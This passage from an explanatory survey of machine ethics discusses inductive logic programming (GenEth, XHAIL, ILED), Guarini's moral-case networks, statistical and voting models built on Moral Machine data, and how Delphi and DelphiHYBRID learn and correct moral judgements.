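| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

Case 3 did not change the principle, because the clause about lane-keeping and autonomy already covered it. In Case 4, which did change it, the driver has started to brake and the vehicle behind will hit the car, so leaving the driver alone is dangerous. This was still the preferred action under the old principle, because it respects the driver's autonomy and does not affect lane-keeping. The program added a bound of −3 on harm to the first clause to exclude that answer, and a third clause to cover the right one.

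From all six cases GenEth derived this principle. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Staying in lane is at least 1.
- Preventing collision is at least 1.
- Preventing harm is at least 1.
- Keeping to the speed limit is at least 1, and preventing harm is at least −1.
- Staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm are all at least −1.

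In Anderson and Anderson's informal summary of the rule, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They add that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might have to do, or every way the considerations might interact.

### Agreement with five ethicists

To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test. An ethicist and the program face the same dilemmas, and the program passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. They deliberately chose an ethicist's judgement as the standard rather than ordinary human behaviour.

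The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) agreed with the program. No question had a majority against the program, and all five ethicists agreed with it on 17 questions.

These figures are weaker evidence that the principle generalises than they appear, because 60% of the questions were training cases. GenEth always reproduces the labels of its training cases, so agreement on them shows only that the other ethicists share the original judgement. Only about 11 questions were new. Two of these were about assisted driving, one involving a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit and the other a driver braking for a hay bale with no vehicle behind.

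One of the five ethicists also belonged to the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. Agreement is still substantial, but the panel was very small.

The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma on which MedEthEx was built. Anderson and Anderson replied that a system is less likely to work alone in such a sensitive domain, and that agreement was clearer in the other three. They also expected better results if the questions made the ethically relevant features clearer. That would probably raise the score, but it would also remove an important difficulty from the test. An ethicist who reads a plain description has to notice which features matter, whereas the program is given them.

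### A new case: swerving for a pedestrian

The six training cases do not cover whether a car should leave its lane to save someone. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car can avoid a collision only by swerving out of its lane. With the features in their usual order, swerving scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 2) and not intervening scores (−1, 1, 1, 0, −2). These scores and the calculations that follow are an independent check and do not come from the Andersons' paper.

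Subtracting the second list from the first gives (2, −2, −2, 0, 4). The difference for preventing collision is at least 1, so swerving is preferable to not intervening. Reversing the subtraction gives (−2, 2, 2, 0, −4). The difference for staying in lane is then at least 1, so not intervening is also preferable to swerving. When each action is preferable to the other, the two are equally good in the Andersons' scheme, so the car may choose either.

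The cause is that "staying in lane is at least 1" is a sufficient condition by itself, however many people get hurt. No training case sets lane-keeping against harm or collision, so the program did not learn to limit this condition. Case 1 comes close, since the driver rightly leaves the lane to avoid an object. But the driver has left the lane whether or not the car takes control, so both actions score −1 for lane-keeping. Subtracting one score from the other removes the only evidence that leaving a lane can be right.

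Fixed weights don't settle the matter either. Unlike the medical cases, the six driving cases fit a weighted sum. Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 give positive totals of 2, 2, 4, 7, 2 and 2, so they reproduce every label. For the pedestrian, the total for swerving is 2 − 4 − 2 + 0 + 8 = 4, so the car swerves. But if the weight for lane-keeping is 10 instead of 2, the training totals are all still positive, while the total for swerving is −12, so the car stays in its lane. Three rules fit the training set perfectly but give different answers: swerve, don't swerve, and either will do. Nothing in the six cases shows which answer is right, though it is obvious to most people.

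The natural remedy is to add the pedestrian as a seventh case. If the program raised the harm bound only as far as necessary, as it did for case 4, the first condition would become "staying in lane is at least 1 *and* preventing harm is at least −3", which excludes the wrong answer for this pedestrian. But case 6, where a person is also about to be hit, has milder scores, with harm at 1 against −1 and collision at 0 for both actions. With those scores, swerving differs from not intervening by (0, −2, −2, 0, 2), and the repaired principle again prefers each action to the other. Even the first set of weights gives a different answer, because the total is now −4 − 2 + 4 = −2. Whether the car swerves therefore depends on if a threatened life was scored as 1 or 2. The training set uses both scores, giving 2 to the driver about to be hit from behind and 1 to the person in the road.

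The medical principle has a similar gap. When autonomy is not at stake, harm alone can satisfy one of its clauses and benefit alone can satisfy another. If one action prevents some harm and the other brings a large benefit, each therefore counts as preferable to the other. This conflict never arises in MedEthEx, because trying again never scores below accepting the refusal on either harm or benefit. Its success on the 14 unseen cases therefore does not show that the rule would work in a dilemma with a different structure.

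A choice among three actions causes a further difficulty. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, which a system can use to sort its options from best to worst. Suppose the car can take control, warn the driver or do nothing, and these actions differ only in their autonomy scores, which are −1, 0 and 1 respectively. The last condition makes warning exactly as good as taking control and exactly as good as doing nothing, since the scores in each pair differ by only 1. But doing nothing is strictly better than taking control, because their scores differ by 2, so no ranking is consistent with all three comparisons.

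### What the Andersons say for the method

Anderson and Anderson probably expect that a new case can defeat the principle, since they call its answers to untested cases provisional and usually refine it by presenting more cases. GenEth helps by suggesting what type of case might refine the principle further. Their main claim is that inductive logic programming suits a field in which agreed cases are scarce. Statistical methods usually need many more examples than ethicists have agreed on.

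They also value the method's traceable reasons, and GenEth displays the links between clauses and cases as a graph. If the car takes control from a drifting driver, its justification is the lane clause, which is based on case 2. They say that a support vector machine, a statistical classifier that can also handle relations too complex for fixed weights, gives almost no explanation for its decisions. They considered decision trees too, which sort cases through a series of questions, but found that a tree built from the same six cases covered fewer new cases and was harder to read.

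Covering more new cases helps only if the answers are right, and the pedestrian case shows that a very general clause can result in each action being judged preferable to the other. The argument that the principle gives reasons is stronger. Because the principle is five lines long, anyone can see that the lane clause includes no other duty and ask what happens when a life is at stake. With the scales used here, two actions can differ in only 18,225 ways, so a computer could quickly list the differences for which each action is preferable to the other. An ethicist could then judge the most important of these conflicts and add them to the training set.

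The strongest objection to the method is that a few whole numbers seem too little to capture a moral situation. Anderson and Anderson answer that the list of features grows and shrinks with the cases. They also argue that time and probability affect the value of a feature at a given moment but are not features themselves, so other components of the system should work them out. This keeps the principle simple but leaves a great deal to those components. In the pedestrian case, they would have to estimate who will be hit, how badly and with what probability, and then reduce those estimates to a 1 or a 2.

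### Learning rules that have exceptions

Abeer Dyoub and Stefania Costantini of the University of L'Aquila, with colleagues, have used inductive logic programming to learn rules that label a single action as unethical under named conditions, instead of comparing two lists of scores. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that ethical rules are default rules, which allow exceptions, and therefore need a logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

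This approach uses answer set programming. A rule in this language says that a conclusion holds if certain statements are true and certain others can be assumed false. For example, the rule "a robot may enter a room if someone has called the robot and the room is not known to be private" lets a robot that has been called enter until it learns that the room is private. An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies all the rules in a program. A program may have several answer sets or none.

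Besides the examples, learning such rules requires background knowledge, which is what the system already knows, and declarations, which keep the search manageable by listing the conditions that may appear in a rule. Together with the background knowledge, the learned rules must imply every positive example and no negative ones. Rules learned by GenEth must meet the same requirements of completeness and consistency.

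*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) works through the example of Hal, a robot in a care home, and its ethical teacher, Robin. A resident called Carla asks Hal to fetch her some insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal has not met this situation before, so it asks Robin, who points out that Dave may be diabetic and need the insulin. The training set has six observations of people who have insulin. The three in which the person is known not to be diabetic are labelled "not unethical", and the three in which this is unknown are labelled "unethical".

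The learning system, XHAIL, proceeds in three steps:

1. In abduction, it collects the facts that need explaining, which here are the three "unethical" labels.
2. In deduction, it writes the most detailed rule it can for each one, using every permitted condition that held at the time. For the first person, the rule is that taking insulin is unethical because this is a person, the time is 1, and the person is not known to be non-diabetic. It then replaces the particular person and time with variables, which makes the three rules identical.
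3. In induction, it looks for a compact set of conditions that still explains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

The learned rule is that taking insulin from a person is unethical unless that person is known not to be diabetic. Hal therefore must not take insulin from someone whose medical history it lacks. A rule that applied only to people known to be diabetic would allow this.

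However, people had already made most of the moral decisions. The declarations permit only one substantive condition, whether the person is known not to be diabetic, and XHAIL selected the positive or negated form to fit the labels. It could not have learned that Carla's own need matters, because neither the declarations nor the observations include it. The rule forbids taking Dave's insulin even if Carla would die without it. A rule that only classifies actions as unethical also gives no guidance when every option is unethical to some degree, whereas GenEth can compare two bad options.

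Hal's second lesson is set during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Dave asks for help to go to the bar for a coffee. Hal learns from six observations that it is unethical for a person who has tested positive to go out. Later, when another resident, Sara, wants to go down to the gym, Hal remembers that she tested positive two days earlier, refuses, and explains why. Nobody had mentioned the gym, so Hal has generalised to a new case, as the method should allow. But the learned rule only covers people who are positive at the time of going out, so the refusal also depends on something else in Hal's program treating a two-day-old result as still valid.

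### Revising a rule one case at a time

A robot that keeps meeting new cases needs to revise its rules without relearning everything. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) uses a system called ILED to do this for a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot begins with a rule that giving incorrect information is unethical. A trainer then enters customers' questions with the chatbot's answers and labels each answer as ethical or unethical.

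In the first example, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without giving supporting evidence, and the trainer labels this unethical. ILED's first rule is that every answer is unethical, which is far too broad. After the second example, an acceptable answer with supporting evidence, ILED narrows the rule to answers that lack such evidence. In the third, the chatbot claims that customers will get fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief. The trainer labels this unethical but accepts the fourth answer, which appeals to emotions without spreading a false belief. ILED then adds a second rule, that spreading a false belief is unethical.

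The fifth example does not change the rules. The sixth is another answer that both exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer again calls it unethical. The existing rule already covers this answer, yet ILED revises the rule so that an answer must do both to count as unethical. The final rules agree with all six labels. But Dyoub and colleagues had set out to teach the chatbot that spreading a false belief about a product is wrong in itself. The revised rule allows an answer that spreads a false belief without exploiting emotions, though the other rules, against incorrect or unsupported answers, might still rule it out.

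One more example, a calmly stated false belief labelled "unethical", would expose the mistake, but as with the pedestrian, somebody has to think of it first. Readable rules make that easier, and some evidence suggests that people can use rules of this kind. Dyoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which participants could not work out a concept from the data, but could apply it correctly once they had the rule that inductive logic programming had produced. However, the experiment did not test whether participants could notice what a rule leaves out, which is harder than applying it.

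Cases remain scarce, which Dyoub and colleagues call a big challenge for the whole field. They plan to collect a large number of ethical scenarios for training and evaluating their robot. Inductive logic programming can produce a rule from six examples, but it cannot supply examples missing from the training set. The driving and chatbot training sets each lack a case that would have corrected the learned rule.

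## What do neural networks and statistical models learn from moral judgements?

Neural networks and statistical models learn numerical weights, whereas GenEth requires an ethicist to name the relevant features and produces a rule that anyone can read. Learning weights was long the less common approach in machine ethics. In their 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues found that only about 10% of authors relied purely on learning, while logical reasoning was the most frequent technique.

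Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of moral particularism, thinks that moral questions have right answers but that people don't need principles to find them. Critics asked how anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong without principles. In 1999 Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how, because a network can learn from examples without being given a moral rule. Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion with the vignettes about killing and allowing to die.

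### A small network with no stated principles

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concluded that a network might classify non-trivial cases, but that reclassifying them is more problematic. Reclassifying a case means changing the verdict on it, as people sometimes do when they notice it resembles another case.

Guarini's neural network was trained on 22 cases. Killing someone was permissible if it saved innocent lives, for example, and impermissible if the killer did it and made a lot of money. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reported that the network was relatively good at classifying 38 further cases. Most training cases came in two forms, with Jack and Jill swapped, so the network saw fewer than 22 different situations. The swapping was necessary because nothing in the input indicated that the names were morally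 irrelevant, and the network could become biased towards one sex if Jack and Jill did not perform exactly the same actions. The network also could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts, which Guarini thought more developed moral machines would need to do.

Guarini later built a version called the Moral Case Classifier, which processes a case one phrase at a time. It has a separate numerical code for each of 18 phrases, which cover two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", the network first receives the code for "Jill" through eight input units and computes the values of 24 hidden units, which represent the case so far. It copies these values to 24 context units, then uses them with the code for "kills" to compute new hidden values. After the last phrase, a single output unit should give 1 for permissible or −1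 for impermissible.

Guarini found that training worked much better when the network got target answers while a case was still coming in than when it got only one at the end. Some networks could not learn at all with only a final target answer.

This version had 59 training cases and 267 test cases. If every context unit feeds every hidden unit, the network has 792 connections (8 × 24 + 24 × 24 + 24), far more than the number of labelled cases. Many settings of the connections could therefore reproduce the labels, and only new cases can show whether training has found a useful one.

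Some of the cases are based on an argument about abortion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A kidnapped person wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die if the person disconnects. Thomson argued that if disconnecting is permissible, so is abortion after rape. Guarini trained the network on a view that treats the two differently. It had to accept allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, but reject killing for the same purpose. After training on four cases of each kind, it gave the intended answer in all 33 test cases of each kind.

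Guarini then tested how the network did this. It classified "Jack kills Jill" alone as impermissible, although every training case had included a motive or a consequence. When Guarini replaced the verb with a code new to the network, giving "Jill [blank] Jack, and freedom from an imposed burden results", the network classified the case as permissible. Killing therefore seems to count against an action and freedom from a burden in its favour, with killing weighing more when both are present.

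In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classifies this as impermissible, although its hidden-unit values for the case are closer to those for permissible cases, on a measure that accounts for the spread of each group. The connections from the hidden units to the output produce the opposite result. Guarini suggested that something similar may happen in people who reject abortion after rape, find Thomson's comparison compelling and change their minds. The network can't make that change because it has no process for inspecting its hidden values or offering reasons.

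These results led Guarini away from Dancy's position. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, raised doubts that neural networks support it, and the later analysis describes the classifier as using implicit "contributory standards". Under a contributory standard, a feature counts for or against an action but other features can outweigh it, much like one of Ross's prima facie duties. Nobody wrote these standards into the network, but they make its behaviour easier to explain.

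Guarini's cases are only a weak test of particularism, however. Particularists stress that the same feature can count for one action and against another. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, for example, but a torturer's pleasure arguably makes the torture worse. Killing counted against an action in all of Guarini's cases, so a network could fit them without learning that a feature can change direction. A training set in which some features do change direction would test Dancy's idea more severely.

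### Estimating what each person values

Guarini distinguishes weak contributory standards, which fix only whether a feature counts for or against an act, from strong ones, which also fix how much it counts. Under a weak standard, planning could make a bank robber's killings worse but make those of a country lawfully defending itself less bad. Two statistical models of the Moral Machine's crash choices use strong standards. They give each feature a fixed weight, so a short list of numbers describes a person's values.

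Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe each outcome by counting features of the characters who survive. A female doctor counts as both "female" and "doctor", for example. There are 18 features, *f*₁ to *f*₁₈, which include being a passenger or crossing against the signal. Each respondent has a weight *w* for every feature, and the utility of an outcome is the weighted sum:

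*u* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₈*f*₁₈

If *U* is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course, the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve is:

*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵁ)

This gives 50% when the two outcomes have equal utility, and approaches 0% or 100% as the difference grows.

In the scene described earlier, the car can swerve and save three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or stay on course and save its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Each group has two males and one female, so sex makes no difference. Suppose that a respondent's weights, invented here for illustration, are −0.2 for "old", −0.3 for "crossing on red", 0.8 for "young" and 0.1 for "passenger". Swerving has a utility of 3 × (−0.2) + 3 × (−0.3) = −1.5, and staying on course has a utility of 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.1. The difference is −2.6, so the respondent has about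 a 7% chance of choosing to swerve. With weights of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0, the chance would be about 60%.

A typical visitor judges only 13 scenes, which is too few to pin down 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore let the model use other people's answers as well. They assume that the weights of people in one group, such as a country, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the group's average:

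*wᵢ* ~ Normal(*w*ᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here *wᵢ* is person *i*'s list of weights and *w*ᵍ is the group's average, which Kim and colleagues interpret as the group's moral norm. Σᵍ describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights are correlated. For example, people who value saving infants highly probably also value saving pregnant women highly, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The model estimates all three together from the observed choices.

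As a simplified example, suppose a model has one weight, which averages 1 across the group with a variance of 1. A person's own answers point to 3, but with an error variance of 3. The best estimate counts each figure in inverse proportion to its variance, which gives (1 + 3 × ⅓) / (1 + ⅓) = 1.5. The person's few answers move the estimate only a quarter of the way from the group's average to 3. As more answers come in, the error variance shrinks and the estimate approaches the value they support.

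To test the model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 choices of 10,000 respondents and drew samples of 4 to 128 people. The model learned from each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose consistently as the sample grew. A simpler model that treated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's choices to learn about another. Two other models gave everyone the same weights, one weighting whole characters and the other the abstract features. Kim and colleagues attribute the full model's advantage over the feature-based one to its use of individual values.

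They also compared the model's predictions with how long people took to decide. The 1,727 respondents in the United States, who made 22,451 choices, took longer when the predicted probability was close to 50%. This supports the model, because it did not learn from response times. But the evidence is indirect, since scenes with more characters may also take longer to read.

The assumption of a bell-shaped distribution matters most when a society is divided. If half a country strongly favours the young and the other half strongly favours the old, the group's average lies between them and describes almost nobody. The model would also pull its estimate for each person towards that average, especially when it has only a few of that person's answers.

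A weighted sum may also leave out considerations that matter to people. To address this, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used machine learning to improve a readable model step by step. They noted that standard experiments often identify principles that influence people but don't show what happens when those principles conflict. Their procedure produced a model from the Moral Machine data that can predict the outcome of such conflicts and is still simple enough to explain people's choices.

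### Letting the predicted voters decide

Even exact knowledge of everyone's weights does not tell a car what to do when people disagree. Kim and colleagues left this question aside and pointed to a method by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes. The Moral Machine supplied 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
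2. A program learns a model of each person's preferences.
3. It combines these models into one that approximates the preferences of all the voters.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the combined model predicts how the voters would rank the available options, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Noothigattu and colleagues intend the vote only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that the law does not settle.

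Their example uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which a voter's utility for an outcome varies randomly around an average, *m*. This average is again a weighted sum of the outcome's features. Each utility has a variance of ½, so the difference between two independent utilities has a variance of 1. The probability that a voter prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b* is therefore:

*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = Φ(*m*ₐ − *m*_b)

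Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If *a*'s average utility is higher by 1, for instance, the voter prefers *a* with a probability of 84%.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that in this model, the option with the highest average utility always wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never makes an option lose because it has risen in the rankings. Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. So although different voting rules can in general produce different winners from the same rankings, the designers do not face another contested choice in picking one of these rules.

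The proof compares each ranking that places *a* above *b* with the same ranking after *a* and *b* are swapped. If *a* has the higher average utility, the original ranking is at least as likely as the swapped one, so no qualifying rule can favour *b*. The car can therefore skip the simulated election and choose the option with the highest average utility.

However, the theorem applies to the combined model from step 3, and combining the voters removes some of their disagreement. Suppose a third of voters rank three outcomes in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, another third *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest *c*, *a*, *b*. Two thirds then prefer *a* to *b*, two thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *a*. A single list of average utilities cannot represent this cycle, because it always puts the outcomes in one order.

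The way of combining voters can even decide between two options. Suppose that *m*ₐ − *m*_b is 1 for two voters and −3 for a third. The model predicts that they will choose *a* with probabilities of 84%, 84% and 0.1%, so *a* should win with about 56% of the vote. But if step 3 takes the average of the three differences, the result is −0.33 and *b* wins. One strong preference has then outweighed two milder ones, which a vote with equal ballots is supposed to prevent. (This example is hypothetical too.)

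Noothigattu and colleagues also warn against reading too much into such numbers. They discuss a parallel project by Freedman and colleagues, who asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient and used the answers to break ties between possible transplant plans. The project's weights predict how often people prefer one type of patient to another. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it could be because nearly everyone sees a small difference, so the figure does not show that saving the young patient is nine times as valuable.

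One argument for aggregation is that moral mistakes peculiar to individuals cancel out, though mistakes that most voters share do not. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to more ways of learning preferences and finds many voting rules that select the dominant options. But it leaves open how to stop people from gaining by lying about their preferences or voting several times, which is a practical concern for data from a public website.

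### How Delphi learned to answer in words

Delphi takes a description of a situation in ordinary English, whereas the crash models need a list of features. Jiang and colleagues preferred learning from examples to writing principles partly because principles can conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. They also wanted to rely less on their own moral views. Learning from examples reduced that reliance but did not remove it, because researchers still chose the sources of Commonsense Norm Bank and decided how to convert them into labels.

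Delphi began as T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, which was trained on a large body of text and learned general patterns of English. Further training on several sets of commonsense questions turned it into a model called UNICORN, which Jiang and colleagues then trained on Norm Bank. They chose UNICORN because moral judgements often depend on facts about the world. Judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing that this is dangerous.

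Norm Bank's items pair a query with a short answer, and Delphi's output takes the same form. For example, Delphi labels driving a friend to the airport without bringing a licence as irresponsible, and driving a friend there in the morning as considerate.

In a human evaluation of 1,000 held-out items from Norm Bank, Delphi's answers matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time. These items come from the same sources as the training items, so they test how well Delphi handles new examples of similar material.

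Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the examples (fewer than 2,000) and 93.2% with all of them, though the second figure comes from a larger test set. The remaining 99.9% of the data therefore cut the error rate roughly in half. The high accuracy from so few examples suggests that earlier training on general text and commonsense questions had already supplied much of what Delphi needed, and that the first moral examples mainly taught it how to apply this knowledge.

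The kind of example mattered as well as the number. A model trained only on simple situations, such as "speaking", reached 87.1%. One trained on a mixture that included situations with context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", reached 89.7% with a training set one-seventh the size. Similarly, the program trained on the six driving cases could not learn how considerations interact, because those cases did not combine them.

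### Adding context to a familiar action

To test the effect of context more directly, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that add details of varying complexity to basic actions. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The last two differ by a single word, so a model that relied only on the mention of a child would mislabel one of them. Delphi also labels throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude.

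Delphi's accuracy on this test was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. When added context made people judge an action more or less favourably, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change was also counted. Delphi therefore seems to learn the direction of a detail's effect more reliably than its size. In a dilemma, the answer usually depends on the size of these effects, because every option has something against it.

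The test is good evidence that Delphi does more than look up stored verdicts. But the test is small, and the researchers wrote the situations themselves. Many of the added details also clearly make an action better or worse, so those situations are easier to judge than the case of the refused antibiotic.

What Delphi learned also helped with related tasks. After training on 100 examples for each of the five parts of the ETHICS dataset, it outperformed the comparison models by 2.5% to 100.9% in relative terms. The higher figure means it answered correctly about twice as often as the weakest comparison model on that task. Norm Bank already included commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, so the other four parts give stronger evidence of transfer. With another 100 examples, Delphi detected hate speech better than the best comparison model, by 4.05% and 5.81% on two datasets. It kept an advantage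 when Jiang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other.

### Why the early language models scored lower

In the 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues attributed GPT-3's low score to a lack of moral sense and concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The 2025 version added two later OpenAI models. All of these systems are now outdated, and their scores do not show how well current language models would do.

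| Model | Agreement with Norm Bank labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi, trained on Norm Bank | 92.8% |

The two scores for GPT-3 make the 2021 conclusion doubtful. Adding a few examples to the prompt raised its score by 22.6 percentage points without changing any of its weights. GPT-3 with examples scored higher than the much more capable GPT-4 without them. Much of the original gap must therefore have come from what a few examples can convey, such as the expected answer format or how these workers distinguished "bad" from "a matter of discretion".

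Delphi had the advantage of training on well over a million labels of this kind. The comparison shows that such training helps a model predict a particular group's verdicts. It doesn't show that a general-purpose model with a lower score has worse moral judgement, because it may have applied a different but equally reasonable standard.

### What an accuracy score measures

In all these tests, the correct answer is whatever the labellers said, so the highest possible score depends on how much they agree. If 60% of people would swerve in a certain scene, a model that estimates this share exactly can predict an individual's choice only 60% of the time. If 99% of people condemn an action, a crude model can score 99%. Because the Moral Machine concentrates on trade-offs and Norm Bank contains many uncontroversial judgements, accuracy on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

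For divisive cases, a predicted probability is more informative than a single verdict. Kim and colleagues' model can predict that a person is almost equally likely to choose either outcome. A robot could use that prediction to recognise a close case and ask for help, which it couldn't do from "it's okay" alone.

A matching verdict also doesn't show why the model reached it. Suppose a model labels it wrong to give medicine to an adult who has refused it. The model may have learned that a competent person's refusal deserves respect, or only that the word "refused" often appears in descriptions of bad conduct. Both patterns produce the same answer here, but they would produce different answers about giving medicine to someone who has refused to pay a parking fine, because that refusal has nothing to do with the treatment.

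The models differ in how far people can investigate such questions. The weights in Kim and colleagues' model are easy to read, but they show only how much a feature influences choices. A high weight for "young" does not show whether respondents care about the years of life at stake or protecting the vulnerable. Guarini could probe a network with 18 phrases by changing one phrase at a time, but ordinary English has too many combinations to try them all on Delphi. Delphi's phrases, such as "it's dangerous", sound like brief reasons, but it learned them as part of the labels.

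Jiang and colleagues trace their method to a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951. A philosopher would present many situations to many people, analyse their judgements and identify the values behind them. Delphi draws on judgements gathered on a scale that was impossible in 1951, but it doesn't identify the values behind them, because the patterns it finds remain in its 11 billion parameters.

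## How can fixed rules correct judgements learned from people?

Researchers have developed several ways to correct a learned model's moral judgements with explicit rules, which differ mainly in how much the rules influence the result. DelphiHYBRID, an extension of Delphi, combines rules with learned verdicts, so the verdicts can outweigh the rules. In a system built at Northwestern University, a few moral axioms override anything that people have taught it. A proposal from Carnegie Mellon University and the Wharton School uses learned models only to establish facts, not to answer moral questions.

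### Delphi's errors about human rights

Jiang and colleagues tested how far Delphi had learned the prejudices of the people who trained it. They combined 38 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed every group has all 38 rights, so they counted any disagreement from Delphi as evidence of bias.

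Delphi got 1.3% of the statements wrong, or about 105. Errors were most common for groups defined by wealth or class (6.1%), especially poor and homeless people, and were also common for people from regions in conflict. Delphi made no errors about gender or sexual orientation. It made some about wealthy and non-disabled people, which Jiang and colleagues suggest is because writers rarely mention such advantages except to criticise them.

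When they added the word "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.2%. They took this as a sign that Delphi had also learned people's hopes for a fairer world. But without "should", the statements are ambiguous. "People from North Korea have the right to free speech" could be a claim about North Korean law, which someone could reject without thinking that North Koreans deserve less. The 0.2% is therefore probably the better measure of prejudice.

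Jiang and colleagues removed about half of the errors by adding the corrected public queries described earlier to the training set and retraining the model. The resulting model, Delphi+, got 0.7% of the original statements and 0.1% of the "should" statements wrong. They regard this retraining as partly top-down, because researchers chose which gaps to fill. But crowd workers still supplied the answers, so retraining cannot correct a prejudice that most of them share. In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, principles of justice can be used to overrule widely held judgements, and DelphiHYBRID is an attempt to add such principles.

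### How DelphiHYBRID reaches a verdict

Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, especially on odd questions such as whether it is acceptable to perform genocide if it creates jobs. A person would compare the benefit of the jobs with the vast harm of the killing. DelphiHYBRID imitates this comparison in four steps:

1. It rewords the event and splits it into parts. GPT-3 writes the paraphrases, and a parser divides the sentence at words such as "if", "because" and "by". Here the parts are "performing genocide" and "creates jobs".
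2. It collects verdicts of good, neutral or bad. Delphi judges the original event, the paraphrases and the parts. Rules based on Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", supply further verdicts.
3. It links verdicts that clash. Two verdicts clash if they express the same moral concept but disagree (identity), if one implies something that the other denies (entailment), or if they cannot both hold (contradiction).
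4. It drops the verdicts that cause the most conflict and takes a majority vote among the rest.

The rules in step 2 cannot process English text directly, so they depend on another model, COMET, which was trained on 1.33 million pieces of commonsense knowledge. For "kills a bear", COMET might infer that the person wanted protection, needed a gun and will seem brave. The program counts the words in these inferences that relate to each of Gert's principles, and the rules use those counts. One rule is that an event is probably neutral if it suggests protecting life more strongly than it suggests killing. Under this rule, killing a bear to save a child can be judged neutral.

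Step 4 is a MAX-SAT problem, which means finding the choice that satisfies as many weighted conditions as possible. Each verdict *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the program keeps the verdict and 0 if it drops it. For each clashing pair, *xᵢⱼ* can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the two. The program maximises:

Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*

Dropping a verdict therefore loses points equal to its weight but gains one point for each clash removed. Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. Jiang and colleagues chose these weights because they worked well on development data.

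The following verdicts on the genocide question are invented to show the calculation. Suppose Delphi wrongly accepts the original wording:

| Source | What it judges | Verdict | Weight | Clashes with the first verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Genocide if it creates jobs | Good | 3 | – |
| Delphi | A paraphrase of the same event | Bad | 3 | Yes |
| Delphi | Performing genocide | Bad | 1 | No |
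| Delphi | Creating jobs | Good | 1 | No |
| Rule: do not kill | The whole event | Bad | 1 | Yes |
| Rule: do not cause pain | The whole event | Bad | 1 | Yes |
| Rule: do not disable | The whole event | Bad | 1 | Yes |

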